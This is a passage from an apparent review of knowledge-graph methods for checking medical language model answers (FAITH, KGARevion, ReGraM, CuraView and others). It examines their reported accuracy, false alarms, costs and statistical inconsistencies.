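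To limit this harm, Ji and colleagues use the graph only when p is above 0.7 and s is below 0.3. They report that, on claims where the verdicts with and without the graph differed, human annotators agreed with 69.8% of the verdicts that used the graph and 63.4% of those that did not. These percentages add up to more than 100, which is impossible if the verdicts always differed, because at most one of them could match the annotator's. The sample probably included claims on which the verdicts agreed.

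### How many errors the checkers find

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) screened the output of medical language models against biomedical knowledge graphs. The screening caught 91.9% of harmful content, with an F1 of 85.7%. These figures imply a precision of about 80%, so roughly one in five flagged items was not harmful.

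FAITH's results were weaker on a harder task, finding the most incorrect claim in an answer. UK clinicians picked out this claim in each answer they had rated below the top mark for factuality. FAITH identified these claims with a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.59. In 83.6% of cases the clinicians' choice was among FAITH's five lowest-scoring claims, though this is bound to happen when an answer has five claims or fewer.

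Such scores can still help a program decide which answers to withhold. When the researchers withheld the answers with the lowest FAITH scores, GPT-4o's accuracy rose on the MedQA questions it still answered. Withholding the answers the model was least certain about helped less. The researchers also tried fetching graph facts only for low-scoring answers, which improved accuracy without requiring retrieval for every question.

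Even a perfect fact-checker would miss many failures. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) studied a tool for clinicians and found that factual errors made up only 14% of its failures. In three cases the tool wrongly described the heart drug Monomil XL, once saying it contained clopidogrel, a different drug. Looking up the drug in a graph could catch that error, but not a failure to apply correct facts to the patient.

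### KGARevion: checking facts before the answer

Su, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *KGARevion*, check the model's knowledge before it writes the answer:

1. The model proposes triplets relevant to the question.
2. A version of the model that the researchers fine-tuned on the graph judges each triplet true or false.
3. The model revises the rejected triplets, and the program reviews them again.
4. The model answers using the accepted triplets.

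KGARevion keeps a triplet if either entity is missing from the graph, because it treats the gap as incomplete knowledge. If turmeric and warfarin are both in the graph but are not linked, this rule does not apply, and the fine-tuned model may reject a true claim about them.

The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly. MedDDx-Basic asks the model to distinguish between similar medical answers.

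| Version | MedQA | MedDDx-Basic |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 56.3 | 43.4 |
| Proposed triplets without review | 54.6 | 29.8 |
| Review without revision | 57.3 | 39.2 |
| Review and one round of revision | 61.8 | 48.3 |

Using triplets without reviewing them made the model less accurate than it was alone. Reviewing them recovered much of the loss, but most of the gain over the model alone came from revising them. Across all the question sets tested, KGARevion raised accuracy by an average of 7 points for Llama 3.1 8B but only 2 for the stronger GPT-4 Turbo.

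### ReGraM: staying within a region of the graph

Lee and colleagues compared their system, ReGraM, with KGARevion, using Llama 3.1 8B and PrimeKG for both. ReGraM first assigns the question to one of five topics and splits it into up to three sub-questions. For each sub-question, it collects triplets around the entities and picks up to 15, using a ranking that penalises repetition, as one of KG-Rank's does. It also multiplies each triplet's similarity to the sub-question by a weight that depends on the relation and the topic. For example, "treats" has a weight of 1.5 in a question about drugs and 0.6 in one about genes. The chosen triplets form the region, and what happens next depends on how many there are:

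- With ten or more, the model answers from these triplets alone.
- With one to nine, the model proposes further triplets using only entities in the region. A fine-tuned model called the Reviewer accepts or rejects each one, and rejected triplets get up to two rounds of revision.
- With none, the model answers from memory, beginning with "Based on general knowledge".

The Reviewer therefore never checks the finished answer. A question about ibuprofen and warfarin would probably bring in at least ten triplets, so the Reviewer would not run at all.

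On 1,000 MedHallu questions, the hallucination rate was 89.0% for ReGraM and 90.0% for KGARevion, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Accuracy differed much more, at 43.5% for ReGraM and 10.0% for KGARevion. If both measures count whole answers, at least 32.5% of ReGraM's answers were judged both accurate and hallucinated (43.5 + 89.0 − 100). The judge may have flagged unsupported details in answers that were otherwise right.

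The 42.9% "reduction in hallucination rate" in the paper's summary comes from a different measure. GPT-4o scored each short answer from 0 to 100 for inconsistency with the reference, and no clinician checked the answers. The average score fell from 46.2 to 26.4. These scores are hard to reconcile with the paper's breakdown by topic. For MedDDx-Basic, the overall score is 30.5, but the highest topic score is 14.3.

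### What happened when components were removed

The table shows the percentage of correct answers with and without two of ReGraM's components.

| Test | Full system | No topic weighting | No sub-questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, multiple choice | 54.4 | 56.5 | 55.4 |
| MMLU medical, multiple choice | 65.7 | 67.8 | 68.0 |
| PubMedQA, multiple choice | 64.9 | 67.3 | 67.3 |
| MedDDx-Expert, multiple choice | 45.9 | 39.3 | 41.4 |
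| MedQA, short answer | 51.0 | 2.9 | 19.8 |
| MMLU medical, short answer | 65.5 | 5.3 | 31.9 |

On three of the four multiple-choice tests, removing either component raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.4 points. Lee and colleagues conclude from the short-answer results that both components are essential. But on the MedQA short answers, the system scored 12.2% with both components removed and 2.9% with only topic weighting removed. A fault in the version without topic weighting, such as unusable output, could explain such a low score.

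The Reviewer results raise a similar doubt. Without the Reviewer, accuracy on the MedQA short answers fell from 51.0% to 24.3%, but on MedDDx-Expert it rose from 20.8% to 27.7%. On MedHallu, accuracy fell to zero and the hallucination rate reached 100%. Since the Reviewer runs only when a region has one to nine triplets, removing it should not affect the other questions. A complete failure would make sense only if nearly every question needed the Reviewer, or if something else had broken.

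### Suppressing hallucinations and abstaining

Restricting the model to a region of the graph keeps out unrelated claims, but the region will usually contain something that looks like an answer. Lee and colleagues argue that this makes ReGraM more likely to choose a plausible option when it should choose none. On Med-HALT's None of the Above test, ReGraM scored 19.7%, compared with 22.0% for KGARevion. The difference is only seven questions out of 300, which is weak evidence for this trade-off.

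The design makes the trade-off plausible, though, because ReGraM cannot decline to answer. It is instructed to give a plausible answer even when it finds no facts. For a patient asking about a rare drug combination, "I can't find reliable information on this, so please ask a pharmacist" may be the best reply. Lee and colleagues plan to add a way to abstain. A system that abstains too readily would also be of little use to patients, because it would decline questions it could have answered correctly.

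### CuraView: checking against one patient's record

*CuraView* checks hospital discharge summaries against a graph of the patient's own record, which includes diagnoses, drugs, test results and procedures. For each sentence, the program retrieves the 20 most relevant entities and their one-hop neighbours. A language model then gives the sentence one of four grades: explicit support (E1), indirect support (E2), no support (E3) or contradiction (E4). CuraView detects errors but does not correct them, so it reduces errors only if a person or another program acts on its warnings.

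The researchers had a language model insert errors into summaries for 50 patients, totaling 1,103 sentences. A fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter model found 90.9% of the contradictions, with a precision of 76.5%. It found 83.5% of contradictions and unsupported statements combined, with a precision of 81.2%.

Much of this performance seems to come from fine-tuning. With the general-purpose model Qwen3-Plus, graph evidence gave a recall of 83.3% and a precision of 54.4%. The same model did almost as well with ordinary text retrieval, at 83.9% and 51.6%.

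CuraView's precision would probably be much lower in practice, because real errors are rarer than inserted ones. The paper cites a study in which clinicians found hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences in clinical summaries, or about 15 in 1,000. If 40% of the test sentences contained errors, the program's default rewriting rate, the reported scores imply that CuraView wrongly flagged about 13% of correct sentences. In 1,000 real sentences, it would then find 12 or 13 of the 15 errors and raise about 127 false alarms. If only 20% of the test sentences contained errors, it would raise about 48 false alarms.

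One false alarm shows that a fact can also be missing from a patient's record. A summary correctly stated that a patient had received an intravenous infusion for dehydration. CuraView flagged the statement as unsupported because the procedure records did not list the treatment, although the discharge instructions implied it.

CuraView's graph also contains no general knowledge of drug interactions, so it could confirm that the woman takes warfarin, but not that ibuprofen is dangerous with it. The test left out discharge instructions, the part written for patients.

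### Cost, delay and false alarms

Supplying facts beforehand usually requires one search and a longer prompt, whereas checking adds work for every claim and can't start until the draft is complete. Ji and colleagues report that their small checking models take about 0.3 seconds and cost $0.0004 per claim, compared with 2.1 seconds and $0.02 for GPT-4.1. At those rates, checking five claims one after another would take 1.5 seconds and cost $0.002 with the small models, or 10.5 seconds and $0.10 with GPT-4.1. Alber and colleagues' screening runs in near-real time, according to NYU Langone, where some of them work. ReGraM took 3.9 seconds per short answer and KGARevion took 3.3, but on multiple-choice questions ReGraM took 1.0 seconds and KGARevion took 1.9. CuraView costs about $0.039 per patient when it uses a commercial model.

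False alarms may matter more than these costs. An irrelevant triplet in the prompt may distract the model, but a false alarm can lead it to change something that was right, as happened in Masimov and colleagues' study. Two checking models in that study agreed only moderately (kappa 0.505). Having people review the alarms avoids automatic miscorrections, but reviewers could start ignoring alarms if too many are false. *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (2026) reports that about half of the alerts from a hospital's older rule-based system were false. The paper's own checker, which uses a drug knowledge base, had a precision of 74.3%.

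None of these studies compared giving a model graph facts before it writes with giving it the same facts afterward, so they can't show which approach prevents more errors. Few of them tested answers meant for patients. CuraView checks clinical documents, the prescription checker is for pharmacists, and ReGraM and KGARevion mainly answered exam and research questions. FAITH included LiveQA, a set of consumer health questions, but its clinicians assessed only answers to exam questions.

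Ji and colleagues came closest to patient-facing use by checking answers to consumer questions from LiveQA and MedRedQA. But their checking models were trained on GPT-4.1's verdicts, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o agreed with each other much less often on MedRedQA than on research questions. The checker may therefore be least reliable on the questions most like those patients ask.
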